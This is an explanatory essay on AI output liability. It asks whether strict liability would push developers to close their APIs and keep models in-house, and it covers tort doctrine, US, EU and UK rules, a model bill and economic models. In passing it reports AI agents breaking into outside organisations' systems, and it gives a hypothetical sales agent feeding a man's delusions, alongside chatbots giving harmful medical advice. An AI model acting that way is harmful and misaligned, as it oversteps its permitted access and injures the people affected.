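# Would strict liability for AI outputs push developers in-house and reduce outside scrutiny?

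## What is output liability, and how do developers let others use their models?

Output liability is legal responsibility for harm caused by what an AI model says or does. Deciding who should bear it is harder than for most products, because the developer, the company that trains the model, often sells access to other companies that build products on it. Some proposals would make developers pay for this harm even if they were not careless. One objection is that developers would then stop selling access and keep their models in-house, where fewer outsiders could check them for faults.

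In a hypothetical case, a six-person firm sells clinics a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The firm did not train the underlying model. It pays a developer for an API, an interface through which the firm's software sends text to a model on the developer's servers and gets text back. The firm wrote the instructions that make the model act as a pharmacy assistant and connected it to a database of drug leaflets. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe, and the chatbot says yes. The patient takes both drugs, which together raise the risk of bleeding, and ends up in hospital with losses of $100,000. The firm (the "outside builder" in this debate) has $10,000 and no insurance.

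### Who pays the patient

Under negligence, a company pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. The patient might show that the builder never tested the chatbot on common drug interactions. To collect from the developer, the patient must show a separate failure, such as selling the model to health firms without a warning when it knew the model gave bad advice on medicines. If the developer acted reasonably, it owes nothing, and the patient collects $10,000 from the builder and bears the other $90,000. If both companies acted reasonably, the patient bears the whole loss.

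Proof is another obstacle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk. The patient also cannot sue the model, because it is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 mock jurors stories of harm involving generative AI, and 36% of the jurors put some of the fault on the AI system itself. After the researchers told them that the system could not bear fault, part of that blame often moved to the victim or the person using the AI, who are the same person in the clinic case. This happened in 27% to 73% of the relevant answers, depending on how they are counted.

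Under strict liability, the patient doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. The patient must still show that the chatbot's answer caused the bleeding, but the liable company then pays even if it tested thoroughly. Much depends on which company is liable. If only builders were strictly liable, the patient would still get the same $10,000, which is one reason to make the developer strictly liable.

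Product liability, the law on harm from defective products, is only partly strict, though it is often treated as strict liability. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) describes how American law divides it. When a single item departs from its design, like a bottle with a hairline crack, the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. When the design itself is at fault, most courts weigh its benefits against its risks, and when warnings are missing, they ask what was reasonable. Both tests are close to negligence. A model that gives everyone the same bad answer about ibuprofen looks more like a design flaw than a manufacturing flaw, so product liability may help the patient less than its reputation suggests.

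Product liability law may not cover chatbots at all. Many courts have historically confined it to tangible goods such as cars and drugs, though some now accept mass-marketed software, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026). In a prominent AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation with the app's chatbots. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let much of the case go forward. By the Congressional Research Service's account, the court treated the chatbot as a product for claims about defects such as missing age checks, but dismissed the parts of the product claim that rested on what the chatbot expressed. On that reasoning, the clinic patient would have a stronger claim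 over the lack of an interaction check than over the answer "yes".

The *Garcia* court also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component. On the facts alleged, Google had "substantially participated in integrating its models into Character A.I." (court order, quoted in Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*). Google denied having made the app "or any component part of it" (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). A developer that sells one standard interface to thousands of customers, and has never heard of the clinic chatbot, is less involved in the harm than Google allegedly was. Sharkey thinks it might still be liable, and cites a US Supreme Court case in which the manufacturer of a bare turbine could be responsible for failing to warn about asbestos parts that another company added later. In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive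 extends strict liability to the makers of defective components and software (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). *Garcia* is unlikely to resolve the question in US law, because the parties gave notice of a settlement in principle in January 2026 (*The Mutations of Machine Speech*, 2026).

Suppose a court holds both companies responsible for the bleeding, the builder for 80% and the developer for 20%. Under proportionate liability, each owes only its own share. The developer pays $20,000, the builder pays the $10,000 it has, and the patient is left $70,000 short. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole $100,000 from either company, in practice the one with money. The developer can then try to recover the builder's share, but it can get back only $10,000, so it bears $90,000 of the loss with a fifth of the responsibility. Nguyen and colleagues give a more extreme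 example, in which a defendant with 1% of the fault can owe $99,000. Some US states apply joint and several liability only above a threshold, commonly 50% or 51% of the fault. In those states, the developer in the clinic case would owe only $20,000.

The strictness of liability determines whether the developer has to pay, and the sharing rule then sets the amount. The sharing rule may well matter more than strictness for a developer with many small customers.

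The percentages are hard to establish. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that a victim struggles to prove what each company contributed when different companies supply the data, train the model, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset) and offer it to users. The paper would also shift liability away from the developer when a customer removes the model's safeguards. A Chinese criminal case involved such a dispute over responsibility. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two makers of AlienChat, an app built on another company's model, of producing obscene material for profit. The makers argued that producing explicit content was an inherent ability of the model, but the court found that they had deliberately shaped the chatbot to produce it, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026). The clinic builder, which wrote its own instructions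 and added its own database, would face a similar dispute in a civil case.

Contracts can shift the losses again. Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and the companies that deploy their models to settle by contract how they share the risk. One possible term is an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's legal losses. If the clinic builder has indemnified the developer in full, it owes the developer all $100,000 instead of $80,000, but it still has only $10,000. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the damages a court would award, and no contract changes that. The same promise would be worth more from a large hospital-software company, which suggests the kind of customer a worried developer would keep.

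Even companies that have raised a lot of money can fail this way. Character Technologies raised $193 million in 2023, according to Garcia, and filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company ran its own model, so it was not an API customer like the clinic builder, but a developer deciding whom to supply could still conclude that a well-funded customer might go bankrupt.

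### Five ways a model reaches its users

The clinic builder used an open API, which almost any paying customer can sign up for. The developer could have offered its model in other ways, each of which changes who has control and who holds the evidence.

| Route | Who controls the use | Who keeps the logs | Who can examine the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights: the developer publishes the model's parameters | Whoever runs a copy | Whoever runs a copy, if they choose to | Anyone with suitable hardware, down to the parameters |
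| Open API | The builder designs the product; the developer sets terms and can cut the builder off | Potentially both, each with part of the picture | Anyone who signs up, by sending requests and reading replies |
| Selected-partner access: only organisations the developer has vetted | The developer and its partners, by contract | Either or both, depending on the contract | Partners, and testers whom the developer invites |
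| First-party product: the developer's own chatbot or agent | The developer | The developer | Any user, but only through the finished product |
| Internal deployment: use inside the developer alone | The developer | The developer | Employees, plus outsiders whom the developer invites or the law lets in |

Developers give outsiders the most access, and keep the least control, when they release a model's weights. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) note in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a developer is less likely to have oversight or control of what others do to an open model. They add that a builder with the weights may be better placed to find and fix the risks of its own changes than one that fine-tunes a model through an API. The builder using an API may not know that its changes have created a risk. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on ordinary,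 harmless data accidentally weakened models' safety training.

With an open API, the developer and the builder each hold only part of the evidence. In the clinic case, the developer may have the question about ibuprofen and the model's reply on its servers, but it may not know that the person asking takes warfarin or whether a nurse was supposed to check the answers. The builder knows those things but cannot see inside the model. A developer with thousands of customers also cannot know each product well. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year, according to figures Williams and colleagues collected.

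With a first-party product, the record is all in one place, which can help a court. In copyright litigation against OpenAI, for example, a judge ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed. The court accepted OpenAI's own tool for removing them. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) observes that the company under examination therefore also prepared the evidence.

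### Three meanings of "moving in-house"

People who predict that liability will drive developers in-house may have quite different changes in mind.

A developer might sell more products of its own. In the clinic case, it would launch its own medicines chatbot. This is vertical integration, in which one company carries out successive stages of production itself. Rival builders keep their access to the model unless the developer also refuses to supply them, which economists call foreclosure. Many developers sell both a chatbot and an API. A developer that sells directly can still be sued by injured patients. In July 2026 a Florida man, Scott Winters, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in the lung, according to *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (CBS News, 2026).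 OpenAI says the chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals. The case involves no outside builder that could share any damages.

A developer might instead keep its API but offer it to fewer customers. The hospital-software company, which has insurance and a legal department, would keep its access, but the six-person firm would lose it. An academic who could previously sign up with a credit card would need an invitation.

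A developer might also keep a model internal and sell nothing made from it. Google did something like this, according to the facts alleged in *Garcia*. In 2021 two of its engineers wanted to release a conversational model called LaMDA to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and encouraged them to keep developing the technology. They left and founded Character Technologies. So a developer can hold a model back for reasons other than a liability rule, and similar technology may still reach the public through another company. A developer that uses a model only internally also still has some exposure to liability, because an AI agent with an internet connection can injure people who never bought anything from the developer. Nguyen and colleagues mention agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026.

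### The argument as a chain

The case against strict output liability requires three claims to be true: liability raises the cost of serving outsiders, developers respond by closing access, and closed access reduces outside scrutiny. Outside scrutiny means examination of a model by people the developer does not employ, including academics, journalists, courts and regulators.

The first link holds only if a strict rule costs developers more when they supply outside builders than when they sell their own products. Otherwise they have no reason to favour one over the other. In the clinic case, the extra cost could arise because the developer did not write the chatbot's instructions, cannot see the patient, and may end up paying most of the builder's share. That extra cost shrinks if the builder is solvent, if each company owes only its own share, or if the developer can recover the cost through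 higher prices or insurance. The rule must also add to the liability that developers already face under negligence and product law.

The second link holds only if closure is the developer's best response, but cheaper ones exist. A developer could charge health firms more, require proof of insurance, forbid medical uses in its terms or monitor its logs for them. It could also distance itself further from the product instead of bringing it in-house. Williams and colleagues warn that obligations on developers might make them "overly restrictive" towards the builders who modify their models. This gives the link some support, but the warning is a prediction and concerns regulatory duties rather than damages.

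Whether the third link holds depends a good deal on how a developer moves in-house. If it drops its API but sells a public chatbot, researchers can still do some red-teaming (deliberately probing a model for harmful behaviour or weak safeguards), but only through the finished product. If it limits access to selected partners, scrutiny depends on whether independent testers are included and whether they may publish what they find. If it keeps the model internal, outsiders see only what it chooses to show them or what the law can compel it to disclose. Courts can order a company to hand over its logs even if it has no open API, but only after someone has learned enough to sue.

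## Which liability rules exist or are proposed, and whom do they reach?

As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom makes an AI developer pay for every harm its model's outputs cause. In the US, negligence is the only part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that clearly applies to developers, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). European product law is stricter, but victims still have to show that the product was defective. Proposals to go further include the UK Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which opened in October 2026, and the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for US states that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published in July 2026.

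| Rule | Who pays | Standard | API access | Open weights | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence (in force) | Any company whose carelessness causes the harm | Reasonable care | Covered | Covered, unless a court makes an exception | Covered |
| US product liability (in force, unsettled for AI) | Sellers and commercial distributors | Mostly close to negligence | Probably covered, if the model is a product | Arguable for a commercial release, otherwise almost certainly not | Not covered |
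| EU Product Liability Directive (from 9 December 2026) | Makers of defective products and components, including software | Strict, once the victim shows a defect | Covered | Covered only if commercial | Unclear |
| UK Consumer Protection Act 1987 (in force) | Producers of defective products | Strict, once the victim shows a defect | Uncertain for software alone | Uncertain for software alone | Doubtful without a supply |
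| UK Law Commission proposals | Producers, online marketplaces and some others | As now, with a presumption of defect in hard cases | Covered | Probably covered, since downloads count as supply | Doubtful without a supply |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Developers, distributors and deployers together | State defect law plus extra factors | Covered | Covered | Arguable |

### How strict is American product law?

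The parties settled *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and four related cases, so the ruling in *Garcia* that treated a chatbot as a product remains one trial judge's decision, which other courts need not follow.

Courts also disagree about whether older software is a product. In 2023, a federal judge in California allowed product liability claims over certain features of social media platforms. The same year, a California state judge held that such platforms are not products but let negligence claims go ahead. In 2025, a Missouri appeals court decided that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product.

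A victim who persuades a court that a model is a product may still end up arguing something close to a negligence case. Courts usually judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its benefits (the risk-utility test). In the clinic case, a court applying this test would ask whether the chatbot could have checked for dangerous drug combinations without unreasonable expense or loss of usefulness. A court deciding whether the company had been careless would ask much the same question.

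Some courts instead ask whether the product was less safe than consumers expect. Ramakrishnan calls this arguably the only genuinely strict test for a defective design, but adds that courts mostly apply it to failures bad enough to suggest carelessness anyway. A developer that tested thoroughly therefore has a fair chance of winning a product liability case, even though the liability is called strict.

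The developer would have no such chance under a general rule of strict liability, because that rule does not require a defect. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice uses what they learned to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. The developer would have to compensate the wallet's owner under a general strict rule, even though nothing was wrong with the model. The claim would probably fail under the risk-utility test.

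The law professor Ryan Calo predicts in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that American courts are unlikely to adopt a general strict liability rule for AI on their own, at least if they see the technology as socially useful.

### What have American legislators done?

Legislatures could impose a general strict liability rule, but most of their laws and bills are narrower. One California law stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Another lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. A 2025 Michigan bill proposed letting minors harmed by such chatbots sue, including for punitive damages (extra damages that punish the defendant). A 2026 Florida bill proposed up to $10,000 per violation.

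A New Jersey Assembly committee approved a chatbot bill, A5607, on 19 October 2026, two weeks after its introduction. The bill would set rules on chatbots' content and data privacy and open chatbots to product liability claims, according to *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC. Supporters say it follows a model bill that EPIC wrote with two consumer and children's organisations. The National Law Review, which EPIC quotes, describes the bill in a headline as imposing strict liability. But a provider with good safeguards could still win if New Jersey's courts apply the usual test for design defects.

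The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would create a federal right to sue AI developers under product liability principles. In autumn 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when people misuse them. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

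Several of the state measures target whoever offers a chatbot to the public. A developer that dropped its outside builders and launched its own companion chatbot would take on more of this liability, so these measures give it little reason to move in-house.

### Europe and the UK

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. Its extension to software and AI covers only products that reach the market after that date, according to Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*. According to the law firm CMS, the directive also provides for document disclosure and lets courts presume a defect in certain circumstances. These two changes could matter as much to a clinic patient in France as strict liability itself. The patient might, for example, be able to obtain the developer's test results.

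The directive excludes free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside commercial activity. It does apply to products that a company puts into service without placing them on the market, so it may reach some internal deployments that American product law does not cover.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. On 22 October 2026, the centrist parties in the European Parliament split over whether to bring such rules back, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable in the same way as other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, already provides a full rulebook. Kim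 van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development, which could reach a model that its developer never sells.

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for what its AI wrote in search result summaries. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities" and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026).

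Schneier, a security expert, calculates that Google could be producing 16,000 wrong summaries every second. He multiplies an error rate of about 10% by 5 trillion searches a year, assuming that every search produces a summary. That assumption probably makes the figure too high, but even a small fraction of it would expose Google to many claims.

Schneier compares the ruling with an earlier Canadian case, in which Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised a customer. In both cases, the liable company was the one that presented the answers to the public as its own. That company is the developer if the product is first-party, but usually the outside builder if the product is built on the developer's API. This reasoning gives a developer some incentive to supply its model through an API instead of offering its own products to the public.

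The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products in the UK. The act covers AI inside a physical product, but whether it covers software alone is under review, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*. Victims the act doesn't cover generally bear their own losses unless someone was negligent or broke a promise. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, considers English common law flexible enough to deal with harm from AI, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*.

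The Law Commission, which advises Parliament on law reform, provisionally proposes larger changes. It would expand the definition of a product to include AI systems that reach users digitally, and let courts presume a defect where the evidence is exceptionally hard to get. It would also clarify who is liable after someone substantially modifies a product. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the Commission expects to report in late 2027, so a new law is unlikely before 2028.

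Other parts of the British state are also considering who should be liable. The government promised in its October 2026 budget to consult on liability for cyber breaches (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). A month earlier, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had complained that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the companies that deploy their systems. It argued in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that responsibility should lie with those best able to prevent harm.

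### The model bill, clause by clause

The Future of Life Institute has the same complaint about contracts, and its model bill would override them. The bill covers "frontier" AI models, which can work in at least two areas of human thought and could cause death, serious injury or major disruption to infrastructure if they ran without meaningful human control. It excludes models that a company designs and deploys for a single, well-defined task. Suppose the model behind the clinic chatbot qualifies.

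Section 4, on outputs, would treat the model as a product even though the developer supplies it as a service through an interface. It would also treat a harmful output as the product of the model, whether or not anyone foresaw that output. The *Garcia* court treated the chatbot as a product only for claims about defects in the app, not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. Section 4 would let the patient sue over the answer "yes" itself, though a developer might still raise a constitutional free-speech defence.

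**Modification (sections 3 and 5).** The developer would be the manufacturer unless it proved that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning, writing instructions for the model, and connecting it to a source of documents would not count as substantial alteration. The clinic builder did only the last two, so the developer would remain the manufacturer.

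Releasing a model's weights would not exempt its developer from liability. If the developer should have known that the release would enable a particular change to the model, it would remain responsible after that change. If one company builds on another's frontier model, both could count as manufacturers.

Under section 6, developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct was a legal cause of the harm would be jointly and severally liable, so the patient could collect the full $100,000 from the developer. The court would divide the loss among the companies based on each company's role in the harm and the defect and its knowledge of the model's risks.

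**Indemnities (section 6).** The act would void any promise to cover the developer's losses under it, but the developer could still promise to cover the builder's losses. A large hospital-software company could no longer agree to pay the developer's share. It could still pay its own share, so the developer would still have some reason to prefer customers with money.

Under section 7, the patient would still have to show a defect under existing state law, so the bill is less strict than these clauses suggest. Courts would also have to consider whether people could realistically control the model, whether the companies had reasonable safety measures, and whether the developer's testing was reasonable. One factor is whether the red-teamers had enough independence, time and access to find foreseeable failures. A developer could therefore improve its defence by letting capable outsiders test the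 model, though following industry practice would not be enough to defeat a claim. The developer would also have to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against it.

For a developer deciding whether to keep its API, the clauses on modification, sharing and indemnities probably matter more than the standard of liability. Under those clauses, the developer would pay for some of its customers' mistakes and have less room to shift the cost by contract. It would not have that cost if it sold only its own products.

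### Harm without a sale

American product liability applies to companies that sell or otherwise commercially distribute a product. Ramakrishnan points out that this leaves out several ways a model can cause harm.

In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer never releases a model but uses it as a sales agent on online message boards. The agent confirms a man's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. Nobody bought or received the model, so the brother has no product liability claim. He can still sue for negligence, because the developer has a general duty to take reasonable care against foreseeable physical harm.

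The same gap covers models stolen from a developer's servers and models shared privately for testing. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that considers a model too dangerous to release but gives a copy to a trusted outside tester. One of the tester's employees steals the copy and uses it to hurt people. Product liability doesn't apply, but the developer could be negligent if it failed to vet the tester properly.

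Open-weight models are harder to classify under product liability. If a developer publishes a model to gain a commercial advantage, a court might treat the release as commercial distribution. Without a commercial motive, the release is almost certainly not covered.

A developer that fears product liability could therefore reduce its exposure by keeping a model internal, since outsiders harmed by the model would then have to prove negligence. The reduction may be modest, because the usual test for defective design is already close to negligence. The developer could also let academics and red-teamers examine the model privately without losing this advantage, so the difference in liability gives it no reason to shut them out.

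The model bill might close part of the gap, because its definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses a frontier model for their own purposes, which describes a developer using its model internally. But the developer could argue that the bill leaves existing state doctrine in place, including the requirement of a sale or distribution, and a court would have to decide.

### The dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan

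The law professor Gabriel Weil favours a rule that would not depend on a sale. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues for treating frontier AI development much like abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which are already subject to strict liability.

Ramakrishnan and Weil have disagreed in print since 2024, when Ramakrishnan and two colleagues described tort law as mainly a "gap-filler" until governments regulate. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers put other people at risk. Current law addresses that problem badly, according to Weil's summary in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, because victims must prove negligence and courts can award punitive damages only within narrow limits.

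Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether negligence law covers harm that nobody knew how to prevent. Weil argues that negligence depends on whether a developer took the right precautions, and that sometimes no known precaution would have worked. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a serious remaining risk can itself be negligent, just as selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use can be. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling its model's behaviour unpredictable; the developers said they had taken reasonable precautions. But if a jury accepted that defence, the victim would get nothing for negligence, whereas Weil's rule would compensate them.

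Proof of causation is also disputed. A victim who shows that a developer skipped a safety test must also show that the test would have prevented the injury, which Weil thinks is very hard with opaque models. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong, as they have in cases about drugs and missing warnings. Whether they will do the same for AI is uncertain.

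Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability resembles the argument that it would drive developers in-house. A developer would pay for all the harm its models cause but collect only part of the benefit they bring. For example, a university might obtain a model's weights and fine-tune them carelessly to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient might get the wrong diagnosis. If the developer were strictly liable, it might stop supplying such partners, even where supplying them does more good than harm.

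Weil would address this by subsidising beneficial kinds of AI. Ramakrishnan doubts that subsidies would work, because a subsidised developer would still gain by blocking any particular use that might lead to a claim. This argument is based on incentives, without measurements of what developers do. Ramakrishnan also notes that selling chatbots to consumers probably carries more liability than selling to businesses, which could draw a developer towards outside business customers instead.

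Strict liability may also work poorly for the largest disasters. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. The first carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage. The second is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might spare it from paying at all. Weil wants courts to have more freedom to award punitive damages, which could restore some of the incentive if developers paid them after smaller accidents, while they still had the money.

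Ramakrishnan would also change negligence law so that a jury could find a developer negligent when its model clearly malfunctions, without further evidence of carelessness. Courts would extend the duty of care to some financial and emotional harm that negligence law mostly leaves out today, such as fraud by an AI sales agent. Ramakrishnan does not think these changes would be enough without regulation, partly because the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating risks.

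For the clinic patient, the two approaches may differ less than their names suggest. Telling someone on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe looks like a clear malfunction, so under Ramakrishnan's rule the case could reach a jury without further proof of carelessness. Strict liability might not apply at all if lawmakers limited it to abnormally dangerous capabilities, a version Ramakrishnan associates with Weil. That version would cover designing a new pathogen but not answering questions about painkillers. Ramakrishnan objects that many capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software, are much harder to classify.

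## Why might a liable developer stop serving outside builders?

A developer that has to pay for harm can raise its API price to cover the cost. If it could always recover the full cost this way, liability would not change which builders it served. Economists often start from this case because it helps show what has to go wrong before a developer closes its API.

### When it makes no difference who is liable

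In this invented example, the clinic builder can afford up to $100,000 a year for the AI model, which costs the developer $40,000 a year to supply. The chatbot has a 30% chance each year of injuring a patient, who would lose $100,000, so expected damages (the chance of a loss multiplied by its size) are $30,000 a year.

If the builder is liable, it has to allow for $30,000 in expected damages and can pay only $70,000 for the API, which leaves the developer $30,000 after its costs. If the developer is liable, the builder can pay the full $100,000, and the developer still earns $30,000 after its costs and the expected damages. With an indemnity, the fee drops back to $70,000 and the builder promises to cover whatever a court orders the developer to pay, so the developer again earns $30,000. The developer has the same reason to serve the builder in all three cases.

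This benchmark assumes that contracts cost nothing to write and enforce, that both companies can pay what they owe, and that each can see what the other does. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, show that if customers can observe how accurate an AI system is, making the customers liable leads the developer to invest the right amount in accuracy. They compare this with a 2005 result by the economists Hay and Spier about manufacturers whose customers injure other people.

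Whether anyone is liable still matters, because strict liability moves some losses from patients to the companies. If expected damages were $70,000 instead of $30,000, the chatbot would cost $110,000 a year to provide and nobody would sell it. But if the developer built its own chatbot with the same costs and risks, it would lose just as much money. In the benchmark, then, strict liability can take a product off the market, but it gives the developer no reason to bring the product in-house.

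### Why contracts fall short

Suppose the builder can test its chatbot on common drug interactions for $3,000, and the test would cut the chance of an injury from 30% to 15%. That would reduce expected damages by $15,000, so a builder that had to pay for the whole loss would run the test. But the six-person firm can lose at most its $10,000, so the test would save it only $1,500 and it would skip the test. The developer can charge the firm more to cover the extra risk, but the firm still wouldn't run the test.

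The developer could require the test in its contract, but it would then have to check that every customer in a risky field ran the test and reran it after each change to its chatbot. The builder has a similar problem, since it can't see how much the developer spent on making the AI model accurate.

The two companies must also agree on how large the risk is. If the developer puts the chance of an injury at 30% and the builder puts it at 5%, the developer will want $30,000 to cover a risk that the builder values at $5,000. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) suggests that such disagreements help explain why many plastics makers stopped supplying American manufacturers of medical implants in the 1990s instead of relying on indemnities. The paper adds that complex contracts with many small buyers probably cost too much to write relative to the small profit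 from those buyers.

Insurance could make up for the builder's lack of money, but an insurer needs to estimate the risk too. It may worry that one fault in a widely used AI model could injure the customers of thousands of builders at about the same time.

Galasso and Luo expect suppliers to withdraw mainly where harm is hard to predict and many buyers are small firms that would go bankrupt if they lost a large claim. They name AI and robotics as fields where this might happen, though their evidence comes from implants.

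The law can also stop companies from shifting the cost of liability by contract. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would void builders' promises to cover the developer's losses, and De Chiara and colleagues note that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive restricts clauses that limit a company's liability. Such restrictions do less to discourage developers from supplying builders if they protect only the victim's claim and let the companies divide the cost between themselves afterwards.

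Without indemnities, the developer can still raise its fee, but it may have to charge careful and careless builders the same. Expected damages might be $15,000 for a health customer that tests its chatbot and $30,000 for one that doesn't. If half of these customers test, the developer has to add $22,500 to each one's fee. The careful builders then pay $7,500 too much, and some may leave for a competitor. The customers who stay are riskier on average, so the fee has to rise again.

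### When does a supplier leave a market?

Galasso and Luo use a small mathematical model to show how liability can make a supplier stop serving one group of customers. In the model, one company supplies an input that every customer in a risky market needs. For AI, the supplier is the developer, the input is API access, and the customers are builders of health products.

The builders differ in how much the input is worth to them after they have paid their own development costs. These values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most that any builder would pay. At a price *p*, only the builders who value the input at more than *p* buy it, so the share who buy is 1 − *p*. The input costs nothing to produce, but each sale exposes the supplier to an expected liability of *l*. Its profit is the margin on each sale multiplied by the number of sales:

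profit = (*p* − *l*)(1 − *p*)

If the supplier raises its price slightly, it earns more from the 1 − *p* builders who still buy but loses the margin *p* − *l* on each builder who drops out. Its profit is highest where these effects balance, at 1 − *p* = *p* − *l*, which gives a price of (1 + *l*)/2. At that price, the margin and the number of sales both equal (1 − *l*)/2, so the profit is (1 − *l*)²/4.

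| Expected liability per sale | Price | Share of builders who buy | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 1 | No sales | 0% | 0 |

A liability of 0.4 raises the price by 0.2, so the supplier absorbs half the liability on each sale. It also sells less, so its profit falls by 64%. Once the liability reaches 1, no builder would pay a price that covers it, and the supplier leaves the market.

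Access shrinks well before that point. At a liability of 0.4, two-fifths of the original buyers have left, starting with those who valued the input least. Losing them may barely affect the supplier. In the implant case, the risky market was a tiny part of the suppliers' business, and Galasso and Luo show that a supplier in this position has almost as much reason to develop new products as before.

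The liability *l* can include more than the damages a court is likely to award. The supplier also pays lawyers and loses its managers' time, even in cases it wins, and it may dislike a risk it can't estimate. Large companies may attract more claims, because people with a small chance of winning tend to sue only companies that could pay a large award. A leading AI developer could therefore face a higher *l* than a small one selling the same service.

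The results in the table assume that the supplier can charge the risky market more than its other customers. If it has to charge everyone the same price, it leaves the risky market at a lower liability, because a price that covers the risk also drives away safe customers. When the safe markets are together nine times as large as the risky one, the supplier leaves at a liability of about 0.51 instead of 1, according to the same equations.

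AI developers are somewhere between these two cases. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers pay publicly listed rates unless they agree otherwise with the company. The makers of a recipe app and a medicines chatbot therefore pay the same rates by default, but Anthropic can negotiate a different price with the chatbot's maker.

### Selling access or selling the product

Galasso and Luo's supplier can only sell to the risky market or leave it. A developer can also make the risky product itself. The table below adds that option to the clinic example, again with invented figures.

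| Per year | API | Developer's own chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| Cost of supply | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Profit if the developer is not liable | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected damages | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| Profit if the developer is liable | $30,000 | $35,000 |
| Profit if the developer is liable and the builder tests | $45,000 | $35,000 |

The developer's own chatbot brings in more money because clinics pay the developer directly. It also costs more, since the developer must find the clinics, employ people who understand medicines and keep the leaflet database up to date. Expected damages are lower because the developer does its own testing of the chatbot.

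Without liability, the developer prefers to offer the API, which earns $10,000 more than moving in-house. With liability, moving in-house still costs it that $10,000 but saves $15,000 in damages, so it closes the API to clinic builders. Liability gives a developer reason to move in-house only where the added control lowers its expected damages by more than the move costs.

Control might not lower expected damages by that much. If the developer's own chatbot had expected damages of $25,000, moving in-house would save only $5,000, so the developer would keep the API. A developer that has never worked with clinics might well run a more dangerous chatbot than an experienced hospital-software company. Patients would also deal with the developer directly, which may bring it more claims.

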